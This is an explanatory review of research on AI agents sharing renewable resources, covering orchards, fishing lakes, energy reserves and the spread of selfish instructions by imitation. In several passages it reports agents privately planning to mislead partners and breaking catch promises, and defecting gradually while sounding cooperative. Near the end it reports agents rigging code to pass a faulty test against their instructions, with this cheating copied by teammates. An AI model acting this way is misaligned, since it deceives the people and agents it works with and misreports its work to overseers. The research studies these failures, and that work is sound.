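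The same gradual method had the opposite result in an orchard. Groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five repetitions, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents, which abandoned the restraint they had learned in smaller groups. Willis, Du and colleagues attribute this to each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage in a larger group. But larger groups also had less fruit per agent, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of scarcity and group size.

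Sharing rewards did increase the harvest here. Seven agents harvested an average of 295 apples when each kept 33% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%.

Several measurements can help tell the two explanations apart.

| Measurement | If agents have learned greed | If they have failed to learn restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent alone | It preserves the apples | It may strip them anyway |
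| Swap one greedy agent for a restrained one | The restrained one earns less | The restrained one earns more |
| Share the rewards | The harvest rises | The harvest may not change |
| Train for longer | The greed persists | Restraint may appear |

The first measurement suggests that greed causes overharvesting. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably even on a small map where random movement sometimes used up all the apples.

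Researchers mix restrained agents, trained with shared rewards, and greedy agents, trained with individual rewards, then compare what each kind earns. Willis, Du and colleagues found that greedy agents did better however many of the others were restrained. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that greedy agents did better only when some of the others were greedy, and that an agent did best by being restrained when all the others were. If Guo, Shi and colleagues are right, a greedy group could be stuck because no agent can do better by changing alone, but a fully restrained group would also be stable.

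Caftory and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of two whole episodes had produced the larger harvest, and used its predictions to reward each agent at every step. The PPO agents then avoided the collapse, and one version of the model learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others beside it. This shows that the agents could learn restraint. But the new reward changed whose harvest counted and also gave faster feedback about the effects of overharvesting, so either change could explain why the agents avoided the collapse.

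Longer training is also an imperfect test, since a learner can stay stuck on a poor strategy indefinitely. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) doubled the training of agents with memory in a commons-harvest game to 14 million frames. Most types barely improved, but one, which had access to the other agents' true rewards, kept improving, so stopping at the usual length would have underestimated its performance.

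Greed also can't explain the whole loss. Even after recovering, the seven agents in Willis, Du and colleagues' study collected fewer apples than one agent could alone. With fully shared rewards, all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in a corner while the seventh harvested, but they did not learn to do this.

### Language models that stopped waiting

Agents that run on language models can write down their conclusions, which provides another kind of evidence. An early study, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024), found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were inclined to cooperate in a commons-harvest game but showed no clear understanding of how to do so effectively. Their problem seems to be a failure to learn restraint more than greed.

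*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in teams of five agents that could not talk to each other. Each team played the same orchard five times, for up to 400 steps each time. The models received no further training between trials, but the agents kept written notes. They had to discover some of the rules, such as how an apple's colour and ripeness affected its value.

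Every team used up its orchard. Most models stripped it early in each trial, and their orchards did not last longer as they gained experience. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow and kept the orchard productive for much longer. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, nearly all of these agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others took the fruit anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

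These agents understood regrowth and had already practised restraint, so their later behaviour is much closer to learned greed than to a failure to learn. A note may not reveal all the reasons for an agent's choice, but the orchards ran out sooner as such notes became common. The other agents in the team were copies of the same model, but this did not sustain the restraint.

Guo, Fang and colleagues also placed one Claude Opus 5.5 agent with four agents running other models. The group emptied its orchard as fast as those other models did in teams of their own. The Claude agent still picked apples when they were most valuable, but it stopped leaving any to regrow. In a different game, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude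 agent earned far less than it had in a team of its copies. One agent could keep the river clean enough for the group by doing most of the work, but it could not keep the orchard from being emptied, because the others could eat any apples it left.

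## Language-model agents sharing a renewable stock

The agents in the orchard could not talk to each other, but discussion is a major part of GovSim, the simulation that includes Piatti and colleagues' fishing lake. Each month, five language-model agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, learn what everyone took, and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover. GovSim's two other settings, a sheep pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same numbers.

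The sustainable catch is half of the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake holds its full 100 tons. The table shows what happens if four agents keep to that and the fifth takes more every month.

| Fifth agent's monthly catch | Stock at the start of each month | Lake runs out in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, … | never |
| 11 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | month 6 |
| 12 | 100, 96, 88, 72, 40 | month 5 |
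| 20 | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 |
| 30 | 100, 60 | month 2 |

In the last row, the agents take 70 tons, the remaining 30 regrow to 60, and the same harvest then empties the lake. Taking even one ton more than 50 each month empties the lake within half a year, because the shortfall doubles when the fish do. If the lake is d tons short of full and the agents take e tons more than 50, it will be 2(d + e) tons short the next month.

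The over-fisher also loses, ending up with roughly 50 to 60 tons instead of the 120 it would have caught in a year by taking only 10 a month. It can gain only if the others catch less, for example 9 tons each so that it can take 14. An empty lake is therefore weak evidence that the agents were selfish, since an agent that cared only about its own yearly catch would have wanted to keep the lake from emptying.

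*Kant-Q* (2026) describes reinforcement learners that competently pursued their own catch on the same lake. They kept the fish stock from collapsing for all twelve months and caught 113 tons each on average, though some caught far more than others (an equality of 0.70). When an algorithm learned a single action for all five agents, each agent caught 120 tons. So when a group of language models empties the lake, either its members are pursuing their own catch poorly or the collapse has another cause.

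### What the early models did

Piatti and colleagues filled each group with copies of one model and tested each model five times in each of the three settings. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the stock for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models never sustained the stock for the full year, and most of their groups used it up in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other.

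These results are dated, but they have been reproduced. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as before. DeepSeek-V3, which was new at the time, also kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run.

### One greedy member

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative group can absorb a selfish member. They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that was instructed to look after only its own profit. A third of these groups lasted the year, compared with 53% of ordinary groups. Average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and equality fell from 94% to 72%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival, then cut back after the others talked to it.

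The survival rates correspond to 5 of 15 runs and 8 of 15 runs, a small difference. The newcomer had also missed three months of discussion, and the comparison groups had no newcomer of any kind, so some of the damage may have come from the newcomer not knowing what the group had agreed.

Agents can over-fish without being instructed to be selfish. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tends to take 20 tons in the first month. Curvo and colleagues placed it in groups with stronger models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini agent to limit itself to a sustainable catch, and the lake survived every run. Four GPT-4-turbo agents also persuaded it to take less, but their lakes lasted only 3.7 months on average.

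An apology and a promise may not have been enough because overfishing had already lowered the sustainable catch. One catch of 20 tons and four of 10 reduce the lake to 80 tons, where the sustainable share is 8. If all five agents then keep a promise to take 10, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. To save it, the agents have to take less than the original fair limit. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three survived.

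A selfish agent did much more damage in an experiment where nobody had told it to be selfish. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use chatbots. One set portrayed users as mostly trying to exploit others, another as mostly trying to help. Five agents without this training kept the lake's stock from collapsing in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one of them with an agent trained on the documents about exploitative users, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and average survival was 3.7 months. When the replacement was trained on the documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

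The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. It privately planned to mislead them in every run, and it broke its promise in 82% of the months after it had made one. In one run it took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because the excess would look like "a minor oversight". By then the lake was down to 60 tons and could sustain a catch of only 6 tons per agent, so even the agreed 10 would have been too much. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which agents build credibility and then defect gradually while still sounding cooperative.

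Even groups made up entirely of agents trained on the helpful documents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, although formatting errors in their answers may have caused some of the failures.

Membership in all of these groups is fixed. Selfish behaviour can still appear and become more common. A selfish agent can provoke the others into taking more, as happened in the orchard, or the others can persuade it to cooperate. But the agent isn't copied, and no other agent takes over its instructions or training, so the number of agents instructed or trained to be selfish doesn't grow.

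### Did the agents understand the lake?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor foresight. Their best evidence comes from adding a sentence to each agent's memory that said the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups given this hint, which was based on the moral test "What if everybody does that?", survived four months longer on average.

For some models, the hint prevented collapse. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini agents without the hint caught 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they caught a perfect 120 tons each over the year. If the agents had simply preferred fish now to fish later, a fact about regrowth should not have changed how much they caught.

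However, the hint combines a moral appeal with a precalculated number, which gives all five agents the same target. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried a wider range of prompts and found that explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical advice. The number could have helped by making up for the agents' poor foresight, or by giving them something to agree on before they had a chance to talk.

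Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' skills separately. Models that chose sustainable catches more often in isolated questions survived longer in the simulation, but even the best chose them at most 30% of the time. Stronger models are better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that foresight in particular helped them survive. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, provide some further support for the role of foresight. They falsely told agents that a shared resource could regenerate, and agents that received information about its current level depleted it less.

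Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which agents must remove rubbish before the house becomes unliveable. The numbers are equivalent, yet eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Perhaps the agents still misjudged the numbers but erred by removing too much, which would destroy a fishery but does no harm in the house.

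### Agents that can't agree on who does what

A group can also fail because its members have no way to divide up the work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussions from GovSim. The total gain was 207 when they prompted each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that, and 400 when they prompted the agents to work out a division of labour from the shared situation and their role labels. They argue that an agent predicting a copy of itself only reproduces its own reasoning, so identical agents keep making the same choice when they should make different ones.

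This is good evidence that coordination matters, but the second prompt also has agents recognise that what one agent takes is no longer available to the others. Recognising this might also correct poor foresight.

Underuse is a cleaner example because greed can't explain it. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each requested resource A, requested resource B, or waited. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Giving each agent a different random number barely changed how often agents chose A (158 of 216 choices, compared with 160 without the numbers), but it varied the choices within groups enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish all eight jobs.

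Agents that work for different people can also fail to prioritize among their users' jobs. In *Worse Together* (2026), teams of four to sixteen agents shared an overnight budget of computing tokens that was too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of eight and sixteen did worse than a single agent handling everyone's requests. A leader instructed to rank jobs by value provided the missing priorities, except in the largest teams.

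*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents fail to cooperate because they are unable or unwilling, by letting them help at no loss to themselves and automating one side of their communication. Some models were not competent enough to help, and giving them explicit procedures roughly doubled their performance. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing made them more cooperative. The reason agents empty a shared lake probably also varies from model to model.

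### An energy reserve at four levels of scarcity

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied scarcity in a simulated energy community, which none of the fishing experiments so far had done with fish. Each group had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. During the day, each agent had surplus electricity that it could store or contribute to a shared reserve. At night, it needed more than it had, and it could draw on the reserve, cut its flexible use or fall back on the grid. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate.

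A reserve of S units with capacity K regrew by

rS(1 − S/K)

each round. This is highest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from it in every main condition. The researchers changed only the regrowth rate r and ran each model ten times per condition. The last column shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, as a fraction of that level.

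| Fastest regrowth per round | Need divided by regrowth | Average shortfall, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0 for all three |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0 to 0.005 |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 0.132 to 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 0.394 to 0.576 |

In the harshest condition, 29 of 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve within 24 rounds, leaving the agents themselves worse off in later rounds. By the researchers' calculations, purely self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would have run it down about as far as the language models did. So selfish aims would cause this depletion only if the agents were also impatient, or behaved as if they were.

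Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and failed coordination could all produce this pattern. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that limited planning caused much of the shortfall. The extra effort did not help the other two models.

Scarcity clearly caused the depletion, but it may not have made the agents greedier. In the first twelve rounds of the harshest condition, their requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest regrowth across the three models. That is about 11.1 kWh, almost exactly what they needed in every condition. With faster regrowth, the same requests would have done no harm. The agents' mistake may have been to keep requesting their usual amount when the reserve could no longer support it.

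### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) changed the distribution of power instead. Four agents share a pool of $120, which doubles after each round up to that limit, so each can take $15 per round without shrinking the pool over time. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. Ordinary agents can take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

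The prompts did not encourage greed. Even so, across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie.

Most kings' choices were bad even for their own payoffs. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it gets a payoff of 25, but only once. A king that takes $15 gets 5 from that and 15 from its share of the remainder, for a total of 20 per round and 240 over the whole game. Kings running on GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left, and their pools collapsed in the first round. In surviving runs that Borah examined, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a far-sighted selfish king would.

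The other kings over-harvested even though they could work out the consequences. When Borah asked GPT-4o-mini to choose a sustainable catch in 50 separate questions, it got every one right. All six models in this test also correctly answered at least 92% of questions about whether patience is worthwhile.

### Laws that the agents write themselves

Agents can also gain power by winning elections or passing laws. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect a leader who proposes an agenda and can misreport the harvest, but each agent still decides its own catch. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can pass laws that bind everyone.

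Rehm's five agents fish in a lake like GovSim's, but each needs 7 units per round to stay in the game. Savings can cover a shortfall, and an agent that runs out of savings is permanently removed. After each harvest, the agents can propose laws written as short Python programs. A checker runs each program on a copy of the game and shows the voters its effects, and a majority vote decides whether the law passes. Laws can limit catches, fine members, redistribute savings or expel someone.

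Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each at three levels of scarcity. The last two columns show how often a group completed twelve rounds without anyone starving. Expelling a member does not count as a failure.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
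| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

At a capacity of 56, the lake can feed exactly four agents, so expelling one would balance supply and need. Across the three levels of scarcity, 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent whom the checker named, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Many would also have expelled more agents than necessary. At the harshest level, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two.

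Self-interest explains only part of the agents' resistance to expulsion. Those facing expulsion voted for it 6% of the time, but even those who would have stayed voted for it only 18% of the time.

Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised success at the harshest level from 2.5% to 27.5%. At the lake's final capacity, the group is 7 units short per round, so the treasury would cover the shortfall for about 14 rounds. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning also raised success to 27.5%, but all of those successful groups succeeded by removing members. A dictator who could enact laws without a vote raised success to only 15%.

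The votes also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. In a controlled test with one expulsion law, 8% of votes were in favour when the checker named the victim and the expulsion took effect at once. When the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would happen only in a later round, 55% were in favour. Most of these voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

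In another test, agents voted on a law that would expel them. With no added message, 4% of votes favoured the law when fish were plentiful, 8% at the middle level of scarcity and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. At this worst level of scarcity, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised support to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

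## How selfish instructions and cheating spread by copying among AI agents

In the fishing experiments, a selfish agent could empty a lake, but no other agent copied its instructions. If a colleague's AI assistant gets better results, however, people can switch to the same model and give it similar instructions.

Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of users who copy each other in this way. The simulation is meant to represent situations such as many assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. An assistant gets more done for its user by sending requests as fast as it can, but when many assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. Decisions about when to send requests come too quickly for a person to approve each one, so the user gives a general instruction and the assistant works out the details.

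### Turning an instruction into a strategy

Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to design a strategy for a game, describe it in plain English and then write it as a Python program. Each request contained either "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", for the Collective programs, or "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish", for the Selfish ones. Every model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each game. The programs then played the games without further help from the models.

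Most programs react to what the others do. In the public goods game, Claude's most typical Collective program contributes in the first round. After that, it always contributes if at least half of the others contributed in the previous round, and contributes less and less often if fewer did. GPT's most typical Selfish program defects at first and contributes only after most of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row. If most of the others defect twice in a row, it never contributes again. A group of only these Selfish programs therefore never contributes.

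A selfish instruction does not always lead to much more selfish behaviour. Willis and colleagues tested the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. In the common-pool game, Gemini's Collective programs showed restraint 33% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude's Selfish programs. For all three models, the word "collective" itself produced common-pool programs closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective programs.

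### Three games

Every game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round an agent either cooperates or defects. The public goods game doubles whatever agents contribute and shares it equally.

In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Everyone then gets 2 units, and those who didn't contribute also keep the unit they saved. For a group of four, the payoffs in one round are as follows.

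| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

The group does best when exactly half its members contribute and worst when it is one contributor short, because the contributions made are then wasted.

In the common-pool game, n agents share a stock S. A restrained agent takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes S/n. If S′ remains after the harvest and the environment can hold at most K, the stock in the next round is

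S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K), up to a maximum of K.

### How users copy each other

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. In every generation, the users' assistants play in random groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, 64, until each has played four games. Willis and colleagues rescale each user's total payoff so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest that a single agent could get. Each user then meets another at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

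1/(1 + exp(−b × (the other's payoff − own payoff))),

where b sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. In the main experiments b is 1, which makes users rather careless imitators. They copy someone with the same payoff half the time and someone who is 0.25 ahead 56% of the time. Even the largest possible lead raises the probability only to 73%.

A user who switches gets a program picked at random from the set that matches the new model and attitude. Users don't copy each other's programs because people usually can't see what strategy their assistant follows. In each generation, a user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance of mutating, so on average about one of the 512 users changes attitude this way. The simulation runs for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the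 best (100%).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs had no effect on copying, the Collective share would average 50%. Selection therefore worked against Collective instructions everywhere except in the common-pool game with groups of 4, and did so much more strongly in large groups.

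The scores of 4% for public goods and 23% for collective risk are both close to what groups get when everybody always defects. That outcome scores 0% in the public goods game, where it is the worst possible, but 24% in the collective risk game with 64 agents, where falling one contributor short is worse.

Collective instructions contributed less to the good result in the common-pool game than it seems. In groups of 4, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and Gemini's programs achieved high welfare in groups of this size whatever the mix of attitudes. When Willis and colleagues raised b to 4, selfish instructions spread to most users and the Collective share fell to 12%, yet welfare rose slightly to 94%.

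The same model did badly in large groups, where even 64 Gemini programs with Collective instructions achieved only half the possible welfare. A developer who tested the programs only in groups of 4 would have missed this.

### Why larger groups favoured selfish instructions

In the public goods game with a multiplier k of 2, an agent in a group of n gains 1 − k/n by defecting, which is 0.5 when n is 4 and 0.97 when n is 64.

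This difference is smaller than it appears, because users compare rescaled payoffs, and the range of possible payoffs is also wider in the larger group. After rescaling, the gain rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If Selfish programs always defected and Collective ones always contributed, then, ignoring mutation, the Selfish share would grow from 50% to 95% in about 24 generations with groups of 4 and about 18 with groups of 64. Both times are very short compared with 2,000 generations, so the gain from defecting can't explain why 40% of users still had Collective instructions in the small groups.

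Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user has a one in eight chance of meeting three others in a group of 4, and practically no chance of meeting 63 others in a group of 64. Programs that contribute as long as enough others do can keep cooperation going for all 20 rounds in a purely Collective group. In a group of defectors, they soon stop contributing, which limits their losses.

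The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but one of their checks is relevant. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evened out luck with partners, the Collective shares in groups of 4 barely changed (40%, 19% and 54%). Collective users' average payoffs must therefore have been competitive, and their survival did not depend on a few lucky draws.

An agent's choice also influences its partners more in a small group. Two defectors in a group of 4 are enough to make Claude's typical Collective program cut back its contributions, but in a group of 64 it takes 32. An agent in the large group can therefore nearly always defect without provoking a response.

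Cooperation did worst in the collective risk game. An agent that contributes gives up 1 unit and gains 2 only if the group would otherwise have been exactly one contributor short, so in a single round contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of this is above one half. In a group of four, if the other three agents each contribute independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly one of them contributes is at most 4/9. In a group of 64, the corresponding chance is at most about 10%. Collective programs also tended to contribute when the group already had more contributors than it needed, so a defector could often keep its unit at no risk.

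### One round at the common pool

In the earlier example of four agents with a full stock of 16, a lone defector takes 4 and the group leaves 6, which regrows to

6 + 2 × 6 × (1 − 6/16) = 13.5.

If the defector does the same in the next round, it gets only 3.4, and its harvest eventually falls below what it would have been with restraint.

With 64 agents, a full stock is 256. A lone defector again takes 4 while the others take 2, but the stock recovers to 254. If the defector continues and nobody reacts, the stock settles at around 252, and the defector takes 3.9 every round, almost twice what it would get by holding back. It does about as much damage in total, but the loss is shared among 64 agents.

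The stock eventually runs out if a third or more of the group harvests intensively in every round. If half of the population harvests this way, 31% of groups of 4 will still, by chance, have at most one intensive harvester and keep their stock. Fewer than one in 200 groups of 64 will be below the one-third limit, because large random groups all have nearly the same mix of members as the whole population. When groups are large, users therefore have almost no successful examples to copy.

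In the newer experiment, Willis and colleagues gave every group 4 units of stock per agent, so members of large groups did not have less to share. In the earlier orchard experiment by Willis, Du and colleagues, larger groups also had less fruit per agent. The newer result is therefore clearer evidence that group size itself matters, but it provides no evidence about scarcity. Halving the stock would change nothing in this game, because every harvest would also halve and the rescaling of payoffs would cancel the difference. Testing the effect of scarcity would require slowing the stock's regrowth.

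### What anonymous agents can't do

The agents in these games are anonymous, have only two possible actions and can't communicate. The users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. Willis and colleagues therefore present their results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

Other arrangements can support more cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in several social dilemmas. A reputation system raised welfare from 7% to only 23% of the way to the best outcome, but with contracts that tied payments to the outcome, welfare reached 80%.

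Playing with a single partner also changes the result. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play 1,000 times in a row. Simulated populations of 12 started with equal numbers of each kind, and strategies that earned more replaced the others until only one kind was left. The cooperative kind won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral kind was narrowly ahead in the other two.

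Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, but their results were very different. Under the simplest prompt in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, the model's aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs and on average earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, 65% of users ended up with GPT and a Selfish instruction when the groups had 64 members. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the method of selection or the number of agents explains such differences. The number of players in each game seems at least as likely a reason, because an agent with one partner can punish that partner's defection without hurting anyone else.

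This protection was weak when agents made mistakes. When 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start and each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Without selection, they would have taken over in 67%.

### Comparing yourself only with your neighbours

Willis and colleagues varied the size of the groups within a population of 512. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the size of the population, with groups of six. Its version of the collective risk game gives each agent 40 units. Over ten rounds, the group has to collect 120 units, or 20 per agent. If it collects less, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

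Of the five models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed its fair share of 2 units per round. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds, then contributed nothing in the last.

Suppose one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents and p is 0.9. The group collects 118 units, 2 short of its target. The Qwen agent has 22 units left and each Gemini agent has 20, but they have a 90% chance of losing everything, so their expected payoffs are only 2.2 and 2. If the Qwen agent had contributed the last 2 units, all six would have kept 20. Withholding them made it much worse off, but its expected payoff is still higher than that of any other agent in its group.

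Huynh and colleagues applied the same copying formula as Willis and colleagues to the models' measured payoffs. In a population made up of a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% if they had picked a model at random. In a population of 30, where agents could also copy members of more successful groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

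In these two studies, cooperation did best when groups were small and the population contained many of them. Nowak's condition for group selection is also easier to meet with small, numerous groups. However, it assumes that groups last, and the groups in these studies form anew for each game. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

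### Advice from the previous generation

In an earlier experiment, language models revised the strategies they inherited. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor chooses how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner again, but a donor could see what its partner had given in the previous round and how that partner's earlier partner had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read and modified the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that are now old.

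Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of their five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups became only slightly more generous, and GPT-4o groups became less generous in all five runs. Initial generosity seems to have mattered for Claude. Its first generation gave 50% to 54% of its resources in the three successful runs and 44% to 47% in the other two, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

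Selection favoured richer agents in every run, so it alone can't explain the difference between the models. Claude's strategies may have been better at withholding donations from agents that gave little, which would have rewarded generosity. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Claude's improvement was also smaller when donors could see only one step of their partner's history.

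Another possibility is that each model shifted the advice in one direction whenever it rewrote it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this bias caused the trends. A control without selection would help separate the two explanations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) later included one in a different experiment.

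### Learning from successful fishers

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) varied scarcity in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fish in a shared lake, must eat a fixed amount each round, and can punish others at some loss to themselves. Nobody tells them how their catch affects the stock. They start with altruistic beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. A run ends when the lake collapses, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

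When fish regrew slowly, groups that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer if they started with altruistic beliefs. Groups that ran on smaller models used up the fish early whatever their beliefs. When fish regrew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Restraint thus helped groups more when fish were scarcer, at least for the larger models. But Gupta and colleagues didn't measure whether selfish agents became more common, so these results don't show that scarcity made restraint spread.

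The researchers also tested what agents gained from learning about each other's success. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither this information nor a shared rule, 17.6 with only information about successful peers, and 27.1 with only a vote on a shared rule. Groups with selfish beliefs that could vote but had no information about their peers lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, and on a shared lake the short-term winner is often the one that overfishes. The agents read about their peers' results and did not copy strategies directly, so this imitation is looser than that among Willis and colleagues' users.

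### Cheating after a teammate's example

AI agents can also copy each other directly, without a user comparing results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by making their program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

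In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This is evidence of how selfish behaviour might spread. The cheating itself was not selfish in the sense of gaining at others' expense, because nothing was scarce and no teammate lost anything.

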